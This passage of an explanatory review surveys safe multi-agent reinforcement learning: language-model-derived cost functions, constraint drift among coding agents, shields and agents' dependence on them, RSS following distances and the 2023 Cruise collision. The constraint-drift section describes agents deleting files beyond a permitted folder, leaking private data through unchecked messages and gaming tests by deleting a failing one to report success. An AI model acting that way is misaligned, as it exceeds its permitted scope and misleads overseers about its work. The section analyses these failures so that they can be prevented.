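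These results support the team limit less strongly than they seem to. Agents with a team limit also estimated future costs from every agent's observations, whereas agents with individual limits used only their own. This extra information may explain part of the gain. The limits were also loose, ranging from 20 to 75 in episodes of at most 80 steps. By the paper's formal definition, the team's cost is at most 1 per step, so a limit of 75 would allow a collision at almost every step unless the program counted each rover's collisions separately.

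Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo cannot be used to compare the two forms of the limit because its agents share a body, so when the ant topples, this affects all of them. Aydeniz and colleagues treat the two forms as equivalent there and tested only the team limit.

### Turning sentences into costs

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Wang, Fang and colleagues want to stop writing cost functions by hand. They argue that writing them takes expertise and careful tuning, and becomes "infeasible and error-prone" when rules depend on context or change often. A driver easily understands "keep left unless overtaking", but a programmer would have to define overtaking, lanes and exceptions, then do it again for a country that drives on the right.

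Their system, SMALL, calculates costs from the written rule itself. A large language model first shortens the rule to one clear sentence. A second, smaller language model turns this sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers trained this smaller model on groups of three rules, so that rules with similar meanings get similar vectors.

At each step, an ordinary program written by the researchers describes what each agent observes in words, such as where the nearest hazards are. The second model turns this description into a vector as well. A third language model reads the rule and the description and judges whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost is then

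ĉ = v · max(0, m)

where v is 1 if the third model finds a violation and 0 if it does not, and m is a score that rises with the similarity between the two vectors. If m is 0.6, a violation costs 0.6. If the model finds no violation, the cost is zero however similar the texts are. The agents then learn by the usual method of maximising reward minus a weighted cost.

The researchers tested SMALL on grid worlds, on simulated robots that had to reach goals, and on a motorway with four rules from the UK Highway Code. It reduced violations considerably in every environment but did not eliminate them. On the motorway, rewards were 10 to 15 per cent lower in some cases. The table shows more detailed results for two ant robots, averaged over three training runs. This version of SMALL builds on HAPPO (first row), a multi-agent relative of PPO.

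| Version | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, with the rule as an input but no costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL, with random numbers in place of the rule's vector | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL, without the yes-or-no judgement | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL, without the hand-written descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |

SMALL reduced violations by about three-quarters for a small loss of reward. The content of the rule matters, since agents with a meaningless vector (third row) broke the rules more than those without costs. Without the yes-or-no judgement, agents became so cautious that they lost more than half their reward. The paper also lists a version without the language model that makes this judgement. The two versions should be equivalent, but this one had a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 10.8, and it is unclear why they differ so much.

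None of this tests the claim that hand-made costs are error-prone, because the agents that SMALL outperformed had no cost function. A fair test would have included agents trained under the same rules with the benchmark's own hand-written costs. Wang, Fang and colleagues used such costs only to count violations afterwards. They therefore judged the sentence-based costs against hand-written definitions. For the robots, for example, a collision means that two agents are less than a metre apart.

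### Where the vagueness goes

People who cannot program can write safety rules as sentences, and a new rule needs no new cost function. But a sentence such as "avoid collisions" does not specify how close is too close. The benchmark's code sets the limit at one metre, and anyone who disagrees can change the number. In SMALL, the limit depends on where the third model switches from "no violation" to "violation", and that distance is not written anywhere in the program.

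The shortened sentence can also differ in meaning from the original. In the paper's illustration, an instruction to "avoid those circles" becomes "Avoid the Blue Hazard Zone". That reading is sensible, but a model made it, and the agents never learn from the original words. The prompt also tells the model to remove "extraneous modifiers". A careless summary of "keep left unless overtaking" could drop the exception, and the cars would learn never to overtake.

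The size of the cost is also a problem, because it reflects how closely the description matches the rule, not how much damage the violation does. A light touch described in words close to the rule could receive a higher cost than a serious crash described differently. The motorway's hand-written costs explicitly reflect severity, with 5 for a collision and 1 for breaking a traffic rule.

SMALL still depends on a hand-written program to describe the scene. If this program omits a cyclist, neither language model can account for the cyclist. Wang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the program is brittle and suggest replacing it with a learned one. SMALL therefore moves most of the vagueness into the language models and leaves some of the handwork in place. Designers could measure this vagueness by wording the same rule in ten ways and checking whether the model finds violations at the same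 distances.

*E2CFD* keeps the rule readable by having a language model write the cost function as code. People contribute some rough cost functions and reject generated ones that clearly contradict the safety requirement. The system trains agents briefly with each candidate, scores the agents, and gives the better candidates more weight in the next round. An engineer can find a wrong distance in this code and correct it. But the language model also writes the formula that scores the agents. If it misinterprets the requirement, the cost function and the scoring formula may contain the same mistake, and the wrong cost function would get a high score. The system also adds the cost to the reward as a simple penalty, without setting a limit that the agents must stay within.

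### When agents pass a rule on

Agents built on language models often receive their safety rules as text, then summarise their work and hand parts of it to other agents. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that a rule can stop being effective during this process, which they call *constraint drift*. Suppose a user forbids a team of coding agents to delete anything outside one folder. One agent summarises the task as "clean up irrelevant files", leaving out the user's precise limit, and the next agent follows that summary and deletes files elsewhere.

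Li and colleagues describe five forms of drift. A summary may omit a rule, or permission to read files may become permission to edit them. Private information may pass through internal messages that nobody checks. Logs may omit why the system allowed an action. Training may reward agents for weakening a rule, for example by deleting a failing test to report success.

Their evidence covers much less than this. They took 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a dataset about privacy leaks in teams of language-model agents, and calculated how many leaks different filters would have caught.

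| Filter | Runs with a leak in the final answer | Runs with a leak in messages or shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| On the final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% |
| On every recorded channel | 2.9% | 4.6% |

This is good evidence that a check on the final answer misses most leaks, but it does not show that any rule drifted. The agents may have received the privacy rule word for word and not followed it, or interpreted it as covering only what the user would see. To demonstrate drift, researchers would have to compare the rule each agent received with the original, and test whether agents with an intact copy leak less. Li and colleagues state that the replay does not test delegated permissions or drift caused by training. The recorded agents also could not react to the filters, whereas live agents might respond by rephrasing the information.

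One proposed remedy is to store each important rule outside the conversation, as a signed record with a scope, a version and an expiry date. Before a critical action, such as deleting a file, the system would check the action against this record instead of relying on an agent's memory of the rule. This would prevent a poor summary from changing the rule, but the stored rule would still have to define safety well.

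In a second test on the same recordings, the strictest filter let no forbidden information through, but it also removed all the permitted information from the final answers, which made it useless. The best filter kept all the permitted information, and its forbidden exposure was 1.7 per cent, within the researchers' limit of 2 per cent. That figure appears to be the share of runs with a leak. If so, the limit is another average, and a filter could meet it while leaking seriously in about one run in sixty.

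Li and colleagues accept that some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague to check automatically. They would leave these to written policy or human review. To use an automatic check, a hospital would first have to decide which parts of a patient's record each agent may see.

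## What agents fail to learn behind a shield, and what happens when its model is wrong

An agent does not have to learn a rule that a shield enforces for it. This becomes a problem if the designer later removes the shield, perhaps because it forbids too much or makes the system harder to verify. The agent may then make mistakes that the shield never let it learn from.

### Snakes that relied on their shield

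In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, set in a maze of corridors. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes.

While the learning agent's snake travels along a corridor, the shield checks each exit from the next crossing. For each one, it uses a model of the other snake's behaviour to calculate the lowest collision risk the agent could achieve over the next 15 steps. The strict version blocks every exit with a risk above 1 per cent. If all the exits exceed that limit, it allows only the safest.

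The researchers trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield and one had the strict shield. The other two had what the paper calls informed shields, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each action they blocked, the same as for losing a game. One informed shield was strict and the other blocked only actions with a risk above 50 per cent. All three shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

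| Shield in training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Looser, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

The rewards encouraged these agents to cut off the other snake. Könighofer and colleagues also trained a more cautious set, rewarded mainly for eating apples. In both sets, the agents trained behind a shield collided more often when tested without it than the agent that had never had one.

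With the strict shield on, it hardly mattered how an agent had trained. The totals ranged from 906 to 925, close enough for chance to explain the differences. The shield improved play while it was on, but the agents learned little from it. In an earlier experiment with a simpler learner, the shielded agent won 96 games out of 100 and the unshielded one won 54, but the shielded agent still had its shield in those games, so the gap doesn't show that it had learned more.

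An agent with an ordinary shield never finds out what a blocked action would have led to, so it has no reason to rate that action badly. The penalty of 100 was meant to supply that information, and it helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the penalty comes too early. An unshielded snake loses points when it crashes, and it learns backwards from there. An informed shield penalises a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, and the danger is harder to recognise that early.

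The penalty may have contributed in two other ways. The strict shield gives the same penalty of 100 to an exit with a 2 per cent risk of collision and to one that makes collision certain, so the agent cannot learn which is worse. The agent also gets little practice at escaping from danger. Once the shield is gone, a single bad turn can put it in a position it has rarely or never seen.

A penalty can be more informative when actions are continuous, as they are for a drone. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract an amount that depends on the size of the correction:

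adjusted reward = reward − α‖u − u′‖²

Here u is the action the agent proposed, u′ is the action the safety filter substituted, and α sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty worked better in their experiments than the others they tried, but they warn that it still does not guarantee an agent that proposes only safe actions. A shield for Snake could similarly penalize the agent in proportion to the estimated risk.

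### Avoiding pedestrians and hitting the curb

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) found a similar dependence in agents trained to drive a simulated car. The car had to follow a curved road on which pedestrians stood at random places. A safety filter corrected the steering to keep the car at least 4 metres from each pedestrian. After training, each agent drove 200 test episodes with the filter and 200 without.

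| Training | Hit a pedestrian, filter off | Hit a pedestrian, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| Pedestrians, filter | 44% | 0% |

The agent trained with the filter had learned something about pedestrians, since it hit far fewer of them than the agent trained on an empty road. But without the filter, it hit about five times as many pedestrians as the agent that had trained unprotected.

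The filter also increased how often the car hit the curb, which by the end of training happened in 30 per cent of episodes with the filter and 8 per cent without it. Ferlez and colleagues explain that steering away from a pedestrian makes the car more likely to hit the side of the road. The filter could correct only the steering and could not slow the car down, because its safety formula does not include speed. Its definition of an unsafe state also left out the curb, even though the reward function deducted 100 points for hitting either a curb or a pedestrian.

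It is unclear how much this matters after training. Ferlez and colleagues say the higher curb-hitting rate also appeared in testing. Yet with the filter on, both agents trained among pedestrians completed the whole track in every test, which should have been impossible if they hit curbs and a curb hit ended a test as it ended a training episode. The agent trained with the filter also earned 28 per cent more reward during training than the one trained without it, so the extra curb hits did not outweigh the benefit of avoiding pedestrians. A designer who looked only at pedestrian collisions would have missed the curb hits.

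### Removing a shield gradually

If agents depend on a shield because they never experience the consequences of unsafe actions, letting them experience a few may reduce that dependence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tests this on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one, a rover with noisy sensors must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In another, an agent must get past patrolling robots whose positions it does not fully know.

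The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In two of the four set-ups, the shield was removed after the first 1,000, either at once or by gradually lowering the probability that it acted from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Set-up | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
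| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the agents were safer than agents that never had one. They broke the rule in about 47 per cent of the 4,000 episodes after removal, while the unshielded agents broke it in 63 per cent of all episodes. The result in Snake was the reverse, probably because Carr and colleagues let the agents keep learning after removing the shield, while the Snake researchers tested each policy without further training.

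The tasks also favoured an early shield because they give a reward only at the end, which an untrained agent seldom reaches without a shield. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, but with a shield it survived for about 47 and reached the exit. In the task with patrolling robots, unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner, where they were safe but earned no reward.

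Gradual removal worked much better than sudden removal, with 5 violations after learning instead of 502. The count of 27 during learning is low partly because the shield was still blocking some unsafe actions for part of that time. The method also requires accepting some violations, and Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield where a violation would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical". A designer who can't accept even one accident has to keep the shield, or remove it gradually in a simulator and hope that what the agent learns there carries over.

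### A proof that a perfect filter costs nothing

The opposite approach is never to remove the shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not leave the agent with a worse policy, although critics object that it will because the agent can never try certain actions.

The proof concerns failures for which even a small probability is unacceptable. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. A *perfect filter* replaces any action that might take the system out of this set with one that cannot, and leaves every other action alone. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and does not change, that every training episode starts in the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the environment's rewards and probabilities stay the same over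 time.

In this argument, the filter is part of the environment. A proposed action then has the effects of whatever action the filter lets through, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Let V_filter be the highest expected reward the agent can reach in this process, and V_safe the highest that any policy can reach without ever risking failure.

V_filter ≥ V_safe, because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged

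V_filter ≤ V_safe, because the actions actually carried out are always safe

The two are therefore equal. Any algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary problems will also find the best one here, and with the filter applied, that policy does as well as the best safe policy.

The last condition explains why the filter has to stay on. An unsafe proposal earns the reward of the safe action that replaces it, which is one of the options Alshiekh and colleagues describe for shields. If the filter changes every right turn towards a cliff into a left turn, a robot that always proposes turning right can be optimal by the theorem. Without the filter, it would drive off the cliff. The proof is therefore compatible with the results from Snake, because it guarantees only the combined performance of the agent and filter.

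Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks. In one it had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and approved the action if the car could stop safely. The other used a neural network to judge whether the car was safe. For comparison, they trained unfiltered agents whose episodes ended at the first violation, and agents with a limit on expected cost.

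Across five training runs per task, the agents with the simulating filter never hit anything. Agents with the neural-network filter did hit things, but less often than either comparison group. Both kinds of filtered agents earned at least as much as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, agents with the simulating filter learned faster and earned considerably more, probably because an unfiltered car that drives fast near a wall spends much of its training crashing.

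These results are encouraging, but they only partly test the theorem. Neither filter was shown to be perfect, and the better one could try out every action in the simulator before allowing it. A real car has no exact copy of the road in which to do this. The policies also ran with their filters on, so the experiments do not measure how much the policies depend on them.

The theorem's conditions also exclude many of the shields that multi-agent systems use. The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that blocks no safe moves, but the conservative shield that made Yang and Yoshida's robots stand still blocked many. It also assumes a fixed environment, and when several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing. If every available action carries some small risk of failure, the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

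Within those limits, the practical advice is to train with the most permissive filter available and keep it on afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found in drone experiments that a controller trained without a filter followed its path poorly once they added one. Such a controller may keep attempting moves that the filter then corrects, which makes the flight jerky. They accept that training with the filter can make an agent dependent on it, but do not consider this a problem as long as the filter stays on.

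### When the real floor is more slippery

Keeping a shield on does not help if its model is wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross five squares beside the edge of a loading dock, and on each square it slips over the edge with probability q. The chance that it falls during one trip is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

The designer accepts a risk of at most 5 per cent per trip and estimates q at 0.01. The formula gives 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, so the shield approves the route. If q is really 0.05, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226. There will be about 23 falls in every 100 trips instead of about 5, while the shield still calculates a risk of 4.9 per cent.

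A relative threshold, which compares each option with the safest one, would hide the error in another way. If the safest alternative route has one exposed square, the dock route is 4.9 times as risky as that route with the assumed value of q and 4.5 times with the true value. The shield would probably make the same choice in both cases, although both routes are about five times as dangerous as the designer believes.

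Shields that forbid any possibility of a violation do not have this weakness. Carr and colleagues prove that their shield remains valid when the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the model has the right set of possible transitions. If the rule only forbids bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. Such a shield would keep the robot away from the edge whether q was 0.01 or 0.05, but it would fail if the designer had assumed that the robot never slips.

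A model can also be wrong about how a machine moves. The proof behind ShieldNN applies to a simplified model of a car as a bicycle. The agent still had three collisions while training with the filter, which Ferlez and colleagues attribute to differences between this model and the simulator's cars.

### Repairing a specification after its assumptions fail

A system can watch for signs that an assumption is false and then change its own rule. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Running the pump when methane is present could cause an explosion. The original specification has two guarantees and, among its assumptions, one that turns out to be false:

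guarantee: if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step

guarantee: if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step

assumption: high water and methane never occur together

If high water and methane do occur together, the guarantees contradict each other, and the original specification no longer determines what the shield should do.

When the monitor detects this, a program that learns logical rules weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. Another program then checks whether a controller can still meet every guarantee. In this case none can, so the first program also weakens the guarantees, and the system builds a new shield from the revised specification. The repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

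Weakening either guarantee would have removed the contradiction. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the duty to pump because they considered pumping in methane highly dangerous. This was a judgement about which accident is worse, since the logic does not determine that.

The agents trained in a mine where the assumption held and were tested in one where it sometimes failed. An episode counted as compliant only if the agent followed the repaired rules throughout. Rewards are negative because they consist of penalties.

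| Method | Compliant test episodes | Reward in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rule | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rule | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, original shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, self-repairing shield | 100% | −765 |

In the fourth row, the shield allowed any action whenever the guarantees conflicted. Two other methods, which trained agents to respect a cost limit, complied fully in training but in only about 1 per cent of test episodes. The self-repairing shield complied perfectly, with slightly less reward. The test somewhat favours it, though, because it measures compliance with the rule that the repair produced, so a score of 100 per cent does not mean that the mine stayed dry.

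To ensure that high water would always clear eventually, the researchers also had to assume that methane would repeatedly disappear for at least two steps in a row. No finite record can disprove this, because a methane-free gap that long could still come later. The monitor can only warn after a long wait.

The other test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the tests it used two per step once the supply had fallen from 64 units to 48. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the original shield, but never with the self-repairing one, which let the agent earn 59 points on average. An agent whose shield had the correct rule from the start earned 76, but the results varied so much over five training runs that this difference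 may be chance. The repair kept the oxygen rule and gave up the goal of reaching divers at some depths. Agents trained with a cost limit also never ran out of oxygen, but they earned only 20 to 22 points.

The repair came just in time. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step and can be as deep as 92, so surfacing can take 23 steps and, at the faster rate, 46 units of oxygen. When the change became visible, 48 units were left. If the faster rate had begun at 40 units, a submarine at the bottom could not have reached the surface, however quickly the shield was repaired. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the system can always satisfy the repaired rule, but the procedure may achieve this by weakening the rule, and in a hopeless situation it could weaken the safety rule itself.

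### Shields for uncertain probabilities

A slip probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01 would not trigger such a repair, because slipping is possible under either value. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) deal with such errors before the agent starts. They estimate each probability from samples, calculate an interval that is likely to contain the true value, and build a shield that is safe for the worst values in the intervals.

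Suppose the designer tests the loading dock floor 20 times and q is really 0.05. The robot has a 36 per cent chance of never slipping in these tests. If it never slips, the simplest estimate of q is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would treat the edge as harmless. The 95 per cent interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use would run from 0 to 0.168. At the upper end, the robot would fall on 60 per cent of trips, so a robust shield would block the route. The designer would need about 360 tests without a slip to bring the worst case under the 5 per cent limit.

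This caution can rule out an acceptable route. If q really is 0.01, the true risk is 4.9 per cent, which is within the limit but so close to it that proving this would take hundreds of thousands of tests. Until those tests are done, the robot has to take another route.

The robust shield also keeps a budget of the remaining risk. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to each state it might reach next, and the worst-case average of these must not exceed the current budget. This solves the problem Heck and colleagues identified, where an agent may take a fatal action in one of two equally likely states but not in both. With a budget of one half, the agent can assign 1 to one state and 0 to the other before it knows which it will reach, and the shield then permits the fatal action only in the first. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe for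 all values in the intervals. Under further conditions, the shield also allows the agent to earn almost as much reward as any policy that is safe in this sense.

The tests used two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid with bombs and a media-streaming buffer, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95 per cent. Shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities often earned high rewards, but they frequently missed the required level of safety when samples were few or moderate. The robust shields met that level except in a slippery version of Pac-Man, where small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could. They earned less at first, but their rewards came close to those of a shield with the true probabilities as the samples increased.

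The proof is stronger evidence for safety here than the tests, which used 15 episodes per evaluation and three training runs. One of the bomb tasks required 99 per cent safety, but an agent that was safe in only 95 per cent of episodes would still complete 15 without a violation almost half the time.

The method still relies on some of the designer's assumptions. Samples alone cannot rule out a transition that has not occurred, so the designer must either state which transitions are possible or set a minimum probability for any that exist. The samples must also come from the environment in which the agent will work. If the designer tests the loading dock when it is dry and the robot later crosses it in the rain, the interval may be very narrow and still not contain the true slip probability.

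## Safety rules in automated cars: following distance, pulling over and stopping

Automated cars need estimates like the slip probability on the loading dock. A car following another has to assume how hard the car ahead might brake and how well its own tyres will grip. If either assumption is wrong, it can crash while obeying its safety rule. Automated cars typically combine learned components, which recognise objects or predict how they will move, with rules that engineers write. Other road users can work out those rules and take advantage of them.

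### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They do not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

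Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a written rule because road testing would take too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Confirming this on the road would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about a rule avoids this problem, but it applies only in situations that fit the rule's assumptions.

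In the system that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, the car uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of manoeuvres such as overtaking a particular car. The RSS rule is hand-written and applies however the car arrived at its plan. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, calls it a "safety seal" for the car's decisions, a role much like that of a shield.

The rules put five pieces of common sense into mathematical form. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. Drivers should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another. To be sure of not hitting the car in front, a car must keep a distance of at least

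d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_rear) − v_f² / (2 a_front)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r and v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each (72 km/h) |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a_accel | The most the rear car might accelerate before it responds | 3 m/s² |
| a_rear | The least it will then brake | 4 or 6 m/s² |
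| a_front | The hardest braking it expects from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, which is 21.5 metres in the example. By then it may be travelling at 23 m/s, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, since that car also moves forward before it stops.

if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s²: d = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres

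if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s²: d = 20 + 1.5 + 44.1 − 25 = 40.6 metres

When the gap becomes shorter than d, the rear car must start braking at a_rear or harder by the end of the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the one in front, provided the front car never reverses or brakes harder than a_front. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. This avoids the exponential growth in computation that occurs with a central shield as the number of cars increases.

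In the line of cars that Brorholt and colleagues studied, most cars could not guarantee the gap to the car in front because the car behind might crash into them. RSS avoids this difficulty by setting a weaker requirement, which a car still meets if another vehicle hits it from behind.

### Who chooses the numbers

The 22-metre difference in the example comes from a single parameter, and both values give a valid proof. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance, one lane at this speed carries about 1,060 cars an hour if the designer picks 4 m/s², compared with about 1,580 at 6 m/s².

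Assuming a braking rate of 6 m/s² is risky because a wet road may allow only 4 m/s². Suppose a car follows at 41 metres, the distance its rule requires, and keeps accelerating during its response time after the car ahead brakes fully. If it could then brake at only 4 m/s², it would hit the stationary car at about 13 m/s, or 47 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a very high value for a_front makes the assumptions almost certain to hold but leads to extremely defensive driving. With an infinite value, a car has to treat everything in front of it as stationary, and the distance in the example rises to 88 metres with braking at 4 m/s². They worry that overly defensive cars would confuse other drivers and block traffic. They propose that regulators set the parameters, with different values for human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

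Regulators already use such numbers. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a model, based on a United Nations regulation, in which a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. The model uses a different rule from RSS for when to brake, but putting its two figures into the RSS formula would cut the distance in the example to about 19 metres. The same formula can therefore give a "safe" distance anywhere from 19 to 88 metres, depending on the figures used.

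The assumed numbers also determine who is to blame. If the driver ahead brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child and the designer has assumed at most 8, the car behind may hit the car ahead and still have responded properly under RSS. This is a good reason not to let companies set these numbers for their own cars. RSS also permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts, so mathematics alone cannot determine it.

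### Drivers who take the gap

A gap of 41 metres also encourages human drivers to change lanes into it, since they can easily fit. If drivers know that an automated car will always make room, they have little reason to wait for a larger gap elsewhere.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this behaviour in recordings made by cars from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In 25,906 short scenes, they found that human drivers cut in front of the Waymo car 706 times and in front of another human-driven car 3,172 times. These totals do not show which kind of car drivers prefer to cut in front of, because each scene has only one recording car and often many other cars.

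| At the moment of cutting in | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 metres | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers left about 2 metres less room in front of Waymo cars, and most of the difference remained when the comparison covered only cars travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But the most dangerous gaps, those under 5 metres, were rarer in front of a Waymo.

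Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they know will give way, or they may feel safer in front of one that brakes smoothly and reliably. The study cannot separate the two. The researchers take the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, but a driver who merges faster than the car behind is also pulling away from it and needs less room. In 91 per cent of the cases involving a Waymo, the gap was not closing when the driver merged. Matching the speeds of the cars behind does not remove the speed difference, which may therefore account for some of the 2-metre shortfall in the gap.

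A field experiment by Soni and colleagues, summarised by Alhuraish and colleagues, provides better evidence of deliberate exploitation. Participants accepted smaller gaps around an automated car and followed it more closely, which the experimenters attributed to the car's defensive driving. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a game-theoretic analysis in which Millard-Ball predicts that exploitation will spread as cars that always yield become common, because the people around them do best by taking the gap every time.

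Nothing in the study indicates that Waymo uses RSS, but under the RSS formula, with the example's parameters and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 45 km/h needs about 21 metres behind one at 52 km/h. A typical cut-in would leave it less than 8. The car would have to brake until the gap was safe again, which would make room for another driver to cut in. A driver who cut in recklessly would be at fault under RSS, but that would do little to protect the passengers or anyone following close behind. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep an extra 2 metres of space when there is traffic in the next lane. This would make each cut-in less dangerous, but it would not discourage drivers from cutting in.

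A hostile driver could also exploit the definition of blame. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated car that had learned to change lanes on a simulated three-lane motorway, with a hand-written check that replaced choices that broke traffic rules. The researchers trained a second car to attack it. The attacker earned points when the automated car crashed and was at fault under rules based on RSS, and lost points when another driver was at fault. A policy that was safe in ordinary traffic crashed often when the attacker was nearby.

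The attacker did this through driving alone, without falsifying anything the other car sensed. The result shows that a driver can cause crashes while remaining blameless under RSS, so a low rate of at-fault accidents in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how a car will cope with someone who wants it to crash. The result does not show that RSS fails, because Zhang and colleagues used it to assign blame, not to control the other car.

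### The Cruise collision

A following-distance rule is meant to prevent crashes, but designers also need a rule for what a car does after one. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had such a rule in place on the evening of October 2, 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane.

Cruise later filed a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The published version has many redactions, but the order of events is clear. Times in the table are in seconds, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

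| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal |
| −4.7 | Having crossed the Cruise car's lane, she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
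| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with a wheel and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Learned and hand-written parts of the car's software failed at different points. Before the impact, a deep-learning model predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian. Those paths were consistent with a collision between the two, but the software did not account for that possibility or its consequences.

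After the impact, the car followed a collision protocol whose parameters Cruise had set out in engineering documents. The protocol estimated how severe the collision was, partly from what the car had hit and which part of the car made contact, and then chose how to stop. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person. Because of this sensible precaution, the car's failure to consistently recognise the pedestrian did not affect its response.

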